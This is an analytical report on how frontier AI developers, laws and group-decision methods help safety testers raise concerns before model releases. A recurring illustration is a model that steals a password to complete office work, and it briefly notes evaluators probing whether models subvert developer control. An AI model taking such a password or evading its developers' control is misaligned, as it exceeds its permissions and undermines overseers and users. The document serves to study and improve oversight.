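In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. One argument for leaving is that companies need skilled people, so enough departures could force them to change. OpenAI's employees used this power in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. He was back within days. But they were supporting their chief executive, and a lucrative sale of their shares was in doubt. A walkout in favour of delaying a product may be much harder to organise.

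People who stay and object can also lose their influence. Hirschman wrote about officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the US government. Their colleagues tolerated them but learned to predict their objections and discounted them. A safety researcher who objects to every launch could end up in the same position, and executives might even feel reassured that someone had argued the other side.

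In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a reason to stay. He imagined a rushed, careless developer where only about ten staff are seriously working to prevent a catastrophe, with few resources and little influence. He thought they could still put in place some safeguards that need few resources. Hirschman's theory also supports staying in one respect, because a researcher who quits still has to live with whatever the company releases, whereas a railway customer who switches to lorries escapes the bad railway.

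OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2026, when it moved its safety staff into its research organisation and its head of safety left. The company argued that safety staff would take part in decisions about models from the start. Critics said that a team reporting within research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web. Early involvement is more useful for passing on information, while independence is more useful when safety staff need to resist being overruled.

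Whether a person should quit or stay probably depends on what they know. Anthropic's leaders had already heard Coxon's argument about racing, so the safety review lost little information when he left, and his posts told the public a good deal. The review would lose much more if the contractor with the transcripts quit, because nobody else at the company has read them properly. The contractor also couldn't legally describe them to a newspaper. Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought, but that he and his colleagues had rarely had the time.

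## What company rules and laws provide for dissent

Staff who stay and object have some support from AI developers' published policies on raising concerns and from laws in California and the European Union. For someone like the contractor with the two transcripts, six questions matter: who may raise a concern, whether it reaches the decision maker unedited, whether it can be anonymous, whether anyone must answer it, who can halt a release, and what protects the person who raised it.

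### OpenAI's documents

OpenAI's rules on dissent are spread across three documents. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out who decides on releases that might pose the most serious dangers. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws. The Raising Concerns Policy covers all kinds of complaints, and OpenAI (2026) summarised the latest version in January. In the table, "silent" means the document has no rule on the point.

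| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Public summary of the Raising Concerns Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may raise a concern? | Any employee, about breaches of the framework or how the company applies it | Lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect an incident | Employees, about AI safety, the law or company policy |
| Does it reach the decision maker unedited? | Silent | Silent | Silent; four departments handle reports of violations |
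| Can it be anonymous? | Silent, but links to the concerns policy | Silent | Yes, through a 24-hour Integrity Line |
| Must anyone answer it? | Promises to track and investigate possible breaches, but not to reply | Silent | Silent |
| Who can halt a release? | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Refers to the Preparedness Framework | Silent |
| What protects the person? | Silent, but links to the concerns policy | Silent | A ban on harassment and retaliation; a right to go to government agencies |

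The contractor would fit badly into all three. The Preparedness Framework gives its right to employees, and the Raising Concerns summary mentions only employees. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts contractors as personnel when it describes screening and monitoring for insider threats.

The Preparedness Framework also invites reports specifically about the company breaking its own rules. A model that steals a password may not have broken any of those rules, because the framework tracks three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), and using a stolen password to finish office work doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

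The Integrity Line accepts a wider range of concerns, including about AI safety. But the people who handle reports of violations work in compliance, legal, employee relations and security, and what they know how to investigate is misconduct, such as a manager bullying someone. A compliance officer who received two odd transcripts might correctly conclude that nobody had violated a policy and close the case without anyone asking whether the model was safe. OpenAI adds that some issues may go to the board's Audit Committee, but a different committee oversees releases.

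Ordinary paperwork is the better route for evidence of this kind. OpenAI requires its report on a model's safeguards to include "any notable limitations with the information provided". That report could include the contractor's doubts, if whoever compiles it has heard of them and thinks them notable.

### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, advises on releases. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. If the members can't agree, the chair decides for the group.

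The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership may reject them or decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". This is reasonable when a chief executive wants to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, since a committee that could delay the decision indefinitely might do so for bad reasons. The same rule also lets a chief executive launch a model without waiting for the group.

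The group also "will strive" to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so a lone objector could presumably persuade it to recommend an extra safeguard more easily than a delay. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but doesn't promise to record disagreement within the group, so the chief executive might not be able to tell a recommendation that passed by one vote from a unanimous one.

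The framework doesn't name the members. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Staff can probably find out who the members are more easily than the public can. But if this former employee's experience was common, some testers would not have known which promise to hold the company to.

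The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the executives and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved, so it can stop an override. However, under the arrangement OpenAI announced when the committee became independent, company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations. The committee can also demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. In the Challenger case, the director of Marshall also had authority, but he had heard only that Thiokol's concern about the cold was resolved.

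All of this may soon be out of date. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no model with "critical" abilities and expected to update the framework again before it had one. Constantin later reported that a rewrite had begun, and two weeks after that report OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which carries OpenAI's denial above its original story, reports that both sides agree senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

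On the more pessimistic reading, someone with a worry that doesn't fit one subject no longer has an obvious place to take it, and nobody below Jain has the job of combining what different people know. A central team might have collected what the contractor, the training engineer and the sales manager each knew about the stolen password. The Next Web also points out that the people now responsible for each subject work inside the teams that ship the product, so they share its deadlines.

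The other reading is that organisations send warnings to central teams "to be filed rather than acted on". A specialist who sits beside the engineers can see a problem early and get it fixed the same afternoon, without writing to another department. Many security teams have moved closer to the engineers for this reason.

Both readings could be right, because information can be lost at different points. Specialists inside each team are better placed to notice scattered facts, and a central team is better placed to combine them. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra weeks after the reported change and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so it can evidently stop a model under the new arrangement. But in both cases people could point to test results, and a vague concern outside everyone's subject would be a harder test of the arrangement.

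The change may also have been less abrupt than it sounded. A spokesperson had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was spread across multiple teams. By then the team had lost two heads. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the next spring to write code as a self-described intern. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026, had the job for about five months. A tester who knew in early 2024 whom to tell about a catastrophic risk would have had to find out again several times by the summer of 2026, whether or not the team still formally existed.

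### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect staff who reported breaches from retaliation, and to provide a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public.

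This is more specific than OpenAI's framework about where a report goes, and the officer at least knows the subject. But like OpenAI's framework, it covers only breaches, so a tester who thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has nothing to report. Chief executives and responsible officers also tend to hear about breaches after they happen, whereas the contractor's transcripts would be useful beforehand.

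Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework lets employees raise concerns about AI governance in general as well as the framework itself. They can do so through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they like, and are protected from retaliation. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigns the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence. A council combines several kinds of expertise, but as in the hidden-profile experiments, its members can only pool information that someone has told them.

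### Asking staff what they think

Anthropic has also asked staff for their views rather than waiting for complaints. Under its 2025 policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company would have required stronger safeguards. Automated tests had become too easy to show whether a model had reached that level, so Anthropic surveyed small groups of staff and reported their answers in its system cards, the safety reports released with its models.

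For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the final count was none out of 16. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of qualifying after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic wrote that it had not discussed the question further with them this time, but suspected that the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for the previous model.

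It makes sense for the company to talk through people's answers with them, because "replace a researcher" is ambiguous, and someone who has only seen the model write good code may say yes without thinking about the rest of the job. But talking only to those who said yes would tend to undercount the people who believe the model qualifies. Suppose three of 18 people sincerely believe it does, and everyone has a one in ten chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 4.2 people will say yes. Going back only to them would correct the 1.5 mistaken answers and leave 2.7, but it would miss the 0.3 who meant yes and said no. A third of those who sincerely said yes might also back down when a colleague asks whether they are sure, which would leave 1.8.

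These effects are small in this example, but they all push towards "no". Following up with everyone, or having an outsider do the follow-up, would remove most of the problem. Anthropic could also publish the answers from before and after the follow-up, with the reasons people gave for changing them.

The reasons behind the answers probably matter more than the count. One in 18 is about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 27 per cent, and it isn't obvious why a vote should settle what is true about a model. The purpose of pooling information here is to find out whether the one person who said yes misunderstood, or had spent a week watching the model do things the other 17 hadn't seen.

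Even so, these surveys reach people who would not have filed a complaint, and they record a minority view, with a figure, in a public document. The company frameworks mostly don't do this.

### California, the EU and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legal duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. It must send each person who reports a danger a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

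The workplace research found that people who never hear back conclude that reporting is pointless, and the monthly update addresses this. The quarterly rule addresses the loss of information as concerns move up to the directors. Both are slow, though. A tester who raises a concern two days before a launch could get the first update four weeks after the launch, and the directors might not hear of the concern until two months after that.

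The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes the sales manager who knows where customers keep their passwords and the person with the transcripts, who is an independent contractor. A protected employee can report a specific and substantial danger if it arises from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee can also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by making a false statement about its safety framework. The theft of two passwords probably would not qualify on either ground.

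The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. But the law protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to a private safety organisation, which is where OpenAI alleged that the three researchers it dismissed had sent confidential information.

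Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes the open letter that the researchers later addressed to three bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The researchers wrote that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI's concerns policy distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, but an account of what an unreleased model did in testing could easily do both.

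The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A company that receives an internal report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. Insiders can also report to the European Commission's AI Office, which in November 2025 opened an encrypted online tool that lets them answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. These provisions may not help a contractor in San Francisco much, since the directive works through the national laws of EU members.

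The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says more about company culture than either law does. It describes signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. The code is voluntary. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy the code, but the framework mentions staff raising concerns only as one way to detect incidents, alongside automated monitoring and user feedback.

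US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. The bill would fill two of the gaps in California's law by protecting contractors and by covering warnings about serious dangers to the public even when nobody has broken a law. It went to committee and had not passed by the end of 2025.

None of these laws lets a worried tester stop a launch or put a transcript in front of a chief executive. They mainly make speaking up less risky, which helps a tester who stays silent out of fear much more than one who stays silent because speaking up seems futile.

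### Outside assessors inside the building

A tester who doesn't trust the internal channels may soon have someone else to talk to. In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own. Whether this helps with the contractor's problem depends mostly on whether junior staff can speak freely to the evaluators.

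On paper, Anthropic lets outside researchers from METR see internal information and publish their own conclusions. Six people from METR have company laptops, desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

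OpenAI's terms are tighter. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the programme OpenAI announced in November gives each of four organisations a defined task. Apollo Research's team of six has four months to look for signs that models subvert their developers' control, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

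That rule removes most of a nervous junior employee's reason to approach an outsider. Assessors also can't read the company's Slack messages, where staff are most likely to have mentioned the concern, so they can't find it on their own. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

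Under a second rule, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

There is a fair reason for this, since employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to read rumors about itself in an official assessment. But OpenAI also learns what somebody said when it is asked to confirm it. If only two of the approved staff knew the fact, the company can narrow the source down to those two people.

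Establishing a finding independently is more promising, because a tip can be useful even if nobody may quote it. Reading 400 transcripts at ninety seconds each takes ten hours. An assessor who has been told which two to open can read them in three minutes, then cite them without mentioning the contractor. This works only if the assessor has access to the transcripts, and by December the scope of that access was in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching any definite finding.

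The other three arrangements differ. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. It takes no payment from the company and states that its access is not "employee-like".

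A worried employee might value the terms Transluce negotiated with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. The committee, which can delay a release, will therefore receive at least one account of OpenAI's testing that company leadership did not write. The findings will include results that Transluce may not publish, on models that only OpenAI's staff can use. Transluce's staff can also read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, so they could find something like the stolen password without being told about it.

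## Tests of methods for drawing out dissent

An outside assessor who reads the transcripts can make up for a tester who says nothing. A developer can also change how its own reviewers exchange evidence, and psychologists have run controlled experiments on several ways to do this. Airlines, NASA and the US nuclear regulator use other methods, most of which they adopted after accidents. The case for those methods depends more on long use than on experiments.

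### Writing judgments down before talking

The easiest method is probably to have everyone write down a judgment privately before discussion starts. It is meant to bring out concerns that people keep to themselves because everyone else seems confident. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 37 per cent of the time when they answered aloud, but only about 12 per cent of the time when they could write their answers down.

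The Delphi method is closer to a safety review than Asch's experiments, whose participants had no evidence to share. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared the method with ordinary discussion. Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

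In the stepladder technique, two members discuss the problem first. The others then join one at a time, each giving an opinion before hearing what the group thinks. In an experiment by Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998, *Extending the stepladder technique*), groups of four ranked 12 items from a crashed plane by their importance for surviving in winter. Stepladder groups produced better rankings than groups that talked all together, and better rankings than their own best member had produced alone. Each round took seven minutes. At that pace, a review with ten members would need nine rounds, or just over an hour.

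To keep testers from committing to a verdict on partial evidence, a developer could ask them to first write down only what they saw and how much it worries them, and to reach a verdict only after reading each other's notes.

### Keeping opinions out of the opening

Andreas Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society's research digest that 90 per cent of group discussions start with members exchanging their preferences.

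Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested the effect of learning other members' preferences in four experiments. In the first three, they gave some participants invented information about those preferences. Participants who received none were more likely to solve the hidden profile. The information did harm even when one of the other members favoured the right option, apparently because people then paid less attention to the facts. The fourth experiment had the same result with groups talking face to face.

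Holding back opinions therefore mainly helps when a group hears concerns but discounts them. Rothmund and colleagues found that people who believed most of the group agreed with them were less likely to find the best candidate than people who believed they were in the minority. Telling participants that the task had a provably correct answer made them judge new facts more fairly, but only if they had not learned what the others preferred.

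Telling a group to hold back its opinions works less reliably. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews three studies in which researchers told groups to discuss facts before preferences. Groups exchanged more information in all three, but only one of the two studies that measured decision quality found an improvement.

A leader's opinion may do more harm than anyone else's. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that groups with a directive leader are more biased towards information that supports their preferred option. Having to justify the decision increased this bias if the decision could prove objectively wrong, as a release decision can. Executives lose very little time by speaking last, but staff will already have guessed their opinion if they have been invited to a launch event.

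At most developers, a group advises and one person decides, which may help. The National Communication Association suggests that advisers can be more open to unusual facts because they don't have to reach a consensus, and that they may feel responsible for offering a distinct perspective. If so, an advisory group loses some of this advantage if it must send the chief executive a single agreed recommendation.

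### Organising the evidence

The hidden-profile experiments showed that groups discuss more of the facts that only one member has when everyone knows who is the expert on what. Dennis Stewart and Garold Stasser (1995) found that such groups also include a larger share of the facts they mention in their agreed written record. Klocke lists expert roles as one of only four measures that had improved decisions in hidden-profile experiments.

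In a safety review, the chair would say at the start, "She is the only person here who has read all 400 transcripts." That takes a few seconds and addresses both the expert's silence and the discounting of what she says. It can also draw attention to how little power she has. In *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), people who knew that decision power and performance were misaligned thought the arrangement less fair and had lower expectations of success. Giving the contractor the right to demand one rerun of a test might make her expertise count for more.

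Another of Klocke's four measures is to rank all the options instead of choosing one. Andrea Hollingshead (1996) found that this improved decisions when groups met face to face but not when they communicated by computer. Ranking forces a group to discuss options it would otherwise drop early. In the invented password case, reviewers could rank an immediate release, a release to staff only, a release without access to saved passwords, and a two-week delay. The third option might never come up in a vote between "release" and "delay". But ranking might not help a review that takes place mostly on Slack.

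The evidence on listing pros and cons is mixed. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, individuals who listed and organised all the information were more likely to identify both the best option and the worst. Coffeng and colleagues gave some groups of Dutch board members a table for rating each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and had other groups draw cards to decide which member would speak for which candidate. Of the 21 groups that used one of these procedures and reached a decision, three chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups that had no procedure.

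That difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers assigned procedures to whole meetings, not to each group at random. Still, there is no sign of a benefit. Groups that used a procedure took longer and felt they had weighed the pros and cons better. The procedures may have failed because the board members had to fill in the table from memory. Letting reviewers consult the transcripts would avoid that problem, but an executive should not take a completed form as proof that the group considered the evidence well.

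Teaching people about their biases also had disappointing results. Klocke trained groups not to dwell on facts that all members already knew and not to favour their first preference, partly through an exercise in which they experienced the problem. The groups discussed more information and favoured their initial preferences less, but made no better decisions. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with structured discussions share more information, but Klocke's result shows that groups can do so without deciding better. A developer that judged a training course by how many facts came up could conclude that it had worked even if decisions were as bad as before.

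Combining several methods may work better. In *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan randomly assigned 44 groups of students, acting as managers of a film studio, to use a combination of techniques or none. Groups that used the combination shared more unique information and made better decisions. The design can't show which technique was responsible, but the result fits Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's argument in *Process gains in group decision making* (2011) that a remedy must improve both the group's discussion and how each member judges the facts.

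### Real and assigned dissenters

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. The role lets a person raise objections without taking responsibility for them, so it might help when concerns go unspoken. It is also meant to stop the group from dismissing objections too quickly.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if people know that an objector is playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance and attributed to other members of the group. Most of these favoured low compensation, but in some groups one member argued for high compensation. The arguments were the same whether participants believed this was the member's true opinion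 or knew that the experimenter had asked for it.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for what they already believed. In a second experiment, which Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers published in 2001, authentic dissent also led people to produce more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the devil's advocate was known to agree with the assigned position. Perhaps people feel they must answer a colleague's objections only when the colleague really disagrees.

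In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers in three-person groups. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Devil's advocacy also reduces this bias, according to Frey and Schulz-Hardt.

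It is less clear whether devil's advocacy improves the final decision. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that it improved decisions but also caused more personal conflict. They warned that the benefit might shrink when the best option is harder to find. Coffeng and colleagues point out that the improvement was small and came from a subset of only 25 groups. The added conflict could be a serious problem for a team that must review another model next month.

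The strongest evidence that authentic dissent helps still comes from the pilot-selection experiment in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). Groups with a single dissenter solved the problem about as often (44 per cent) as groups in which all three members disagreed (43 per cent). A developer might therefore need only one person with sincere doubts in the discussion.

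The board members are a worrying exception. In seven of Coffeng's groups, each member favoured a different one of the three candidates, so one member favoured the best candidate, but none of these groups chose that candidate. They had only 15 minutes for discussion, much less than the student groups with dissent took. Seven groups is a small sample, but dissent may be of little use when a group has little time for discussion.

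A company can use private written judgments to find people who already disagree, though it can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. It can also make criticism more normal. Klocke cites an experiment in which groups first discussed a policy that nearly all members disliked, and then did better on a hidden profile, apparently because they had got used to criticising. A review team could start by criticising an old release that everyone agrees was a mistake.

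### Imagining that the release has failed

In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, members of a group imagine that their decision has failed badly and write down why. Someone with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal, because everyone has the same task. The exercise may also help people notice dangers they hadn't considered.

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people thought of more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. But a method that made people less confident in every plan, good or bad, would produce the same result.

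The remaining measure on Klocke's list provides some indirect support. Before groups worked on a hidden profile, Adam Galinsky and Laura Kray had them think about how events could have turned out differently, and these groups made better decisions. This exercise is similar to a premortem but not the same.

A premortem takes perhaps half an hour, but sorting the results takes more work. If eight reviewers each write down five ways the release could go wrong, they will have up to 40, most of them unlikely, and they could overlook one that matters, such as a stolen password.

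### Methods that rest mainly on use

Confidential reporting is supposed to help people who are afraid to speak, and to get their reports past managers who might dilute them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except when they involve a crime or an accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

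People now file roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that staff will describe their own errors to an organisation they trust. The number of reports does not show how many accidents the system prevents, and as in Edmondson's nursing units, more reports from one airport may just mean more candour. The system also needs experts to read the reports. Removing names does not protect a contractor who is the only person to have read the transcripts.

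Airlines also train junior crew to challenge captains, and captains to listen. This is part of crew resource management, which United Airlines introduced in 1981 after a crew ran out of fuel. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of the training and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour. They had too little evidence to show an effect on accidents, which are rare.

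Hospitals have copied this training from airlines, and hospital deaths are frequent enough for researchers to measure its effect. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent at 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their teams, and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, and any benefit may have come from its briefings and checklists rather than from speaking up. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some of 71 anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up. In a simulated operation, those who took it challenged colleagues no more often than the others. A single workshop may be too little, since airlines repeat the training throughout a pilot's career.

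NASA introduced a formal dissent process after losing the shuttle Columbia, to keep objections intact as they move up to senior managers. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, or put the objection in writing and take it to successively higher managers, up to the head of the agency. Before a shuttle launch in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both formally recorded a "no-go" because of the risk from foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their reasons and launched anyway, and the shuttle returned safely. Both objectors were among the most senior people at NASA, so the case provides little evidence about whether the process works for a junior engineer.

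The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives employees two ways to dissent. An employee who disagrees with a document can file a non-concurrence, and the employee's reasons and a manager's response then stay with the document as it moves up the management chain. An employee can also challenge an established position by filing a differing professional opinion, which goes to a panel that includes someone from a list the employee proposes. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013, arguing that the plant's reactors should shut down until the operator had shown they could withstand nearby earthquake faults. The agency considered his case and rejected it, then rejected his appeal in 2014.

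Peck's concern was therefore heard, whether or not the agency was right. Staff file only a handful of differing professional opinions in a typical year, though the agency has employed several thousand people. This could be because managers settle most disputes informally or because people are afraid to file. An internal study in 2018 found that some employees who had used these routes believed their careers had suffered. Attaching an objection to a document prevents it from getting lost, but also shows the objector's name to every manager who reads the document.

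There is better data on internal prediction markets. Employees trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of its probability. An employee can trade on bad news without telling a manager, so markets might remedy both silence and the loss of information as it passes up the hierarchy. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25 per cent less squared error than experts' forecasts. Google's markets overestimated the chance of outcomes that were good for the company, although such errors shrank as traders gained experience.

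Those markets covered matters such as sales and project deadlines, which the companies could soon check. A market on whether a release will cause a serious incident is harder to make useful, because such incidents are rare and, if the company cancels the release, nobody learns who was right. Traders who bet on an incident also profit if it happens. And an executive who sees the price rise from 2 to 5 cents can't learn from it that two particular transcripts need reading.

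### What false alarms cost

All these methods should bring up more concerns, and some of the concerns will be wrong. Suppose that one release in 20 is dangerous, and that a company halts releases under a rule that catches 80 per cent of dangerous ones but also stops 10 per cent of safe ones. These figures are invented. Out of 200 releases, the results would be:

| | Stopped | Released |
|---|---|---|
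| Dangerous (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Safe (190) | 19 | 171 |

More than two thirds of the halts would be mistakes. The rule is still worth having if letting a dangerous release through does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless halt (19 divided by 8). If only one release in 100 were dangerous, letting one through would have to do over 12 times as much harm as a needless halt.

The length of a halt matters as much as the number of halts. Suppose a full halt lasts 30 days, so the 19 mistaken ones add up to 570 days of needless delay. The company could instead stop for two days, rerun the suspect test, and release the model if the problem doesn't recur. If this clears 15 of the 19 safe models, needless delay falls to 150 days. If it also wrongly clears one of the eight dangerous models, the company has avoided 420 days of delay but released one more dangerous model. That trade is worth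 making if the company can fix the fault in an afternoon by restoring the old model, but not if a mistake could kill people, or if anyone can download the model and the company can't take it back.

False alarms also become more common when many people can halt a release. If each of ten reviewers independently raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe releases, they will stop about 10 per cent of them. If each does so on 3 per cent, they will stop about 26 per cent. Letting anyone trigger a two-day check, but requiring more evidence for a longer halt, would limit the delay from false alarms while still letting worried testers act before they can prove the danger.

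### A combined review

A developer could combine the better-supported methods in the review below. "Strong" evidence means several controlled experiments agree that the step addresses a real cause of bad decisions. "Moderate" means controlled evidence supports the step but is limited, mixed or from a rather different task. "Weak" means the case rests on a single narrow result, use in other settings or reasoning.

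| Step | Point of loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every tester, including contractors, privately writes down what they saw and how much it worries them | Unspoken | Moderate |
| Reviewers read these notes and the original transcripts, and keep them at hand in the meeting | Lost on the way up | Moderate |
| The chair says who knows what, and asks each of those people to speak | Unspoken, discounted | Moderate |
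| Nobody states a preference until the group has gone through the evidence, and executives speak last | Discounted | Strong |
| At least one person with sincere doubts takes part, with enough time to argue | Discounted | Moderate |
| The group imagines that the release has failed and writes down why | Unnoticed | Weak |
| The group ranks all the options, face to face | Discounted | Weak |
| A specific, serious concern triggers a two-day halt and a rerun | Discounted | Weak |
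| Objectors add their own words to the recommendation and get a written answer | Lost on the way up, unspoken | Weak |

The "strong" rating applies to the evidence that early preferences do harm. The evidence that people will obey an instruction to keep quiet about them is only moderate. The order of the steps matters because reviewers who have already chosen a side will read the transcripts less fairly. None of the steps prevents an override, though the last would make one easier to recognise.

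Nobody has tested this combination, but a developer could plant a known flaw in a few transcripts from a mock release and see whether it reaches the person who decides. It could randomly assign 20 mock releases to its usual review and 20 to the new one. If the flaw reached that person in eight of the usual reviews and 16 of the new ones, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With eight reviewers spending three hours on each release, the 40 reviews would take 960 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

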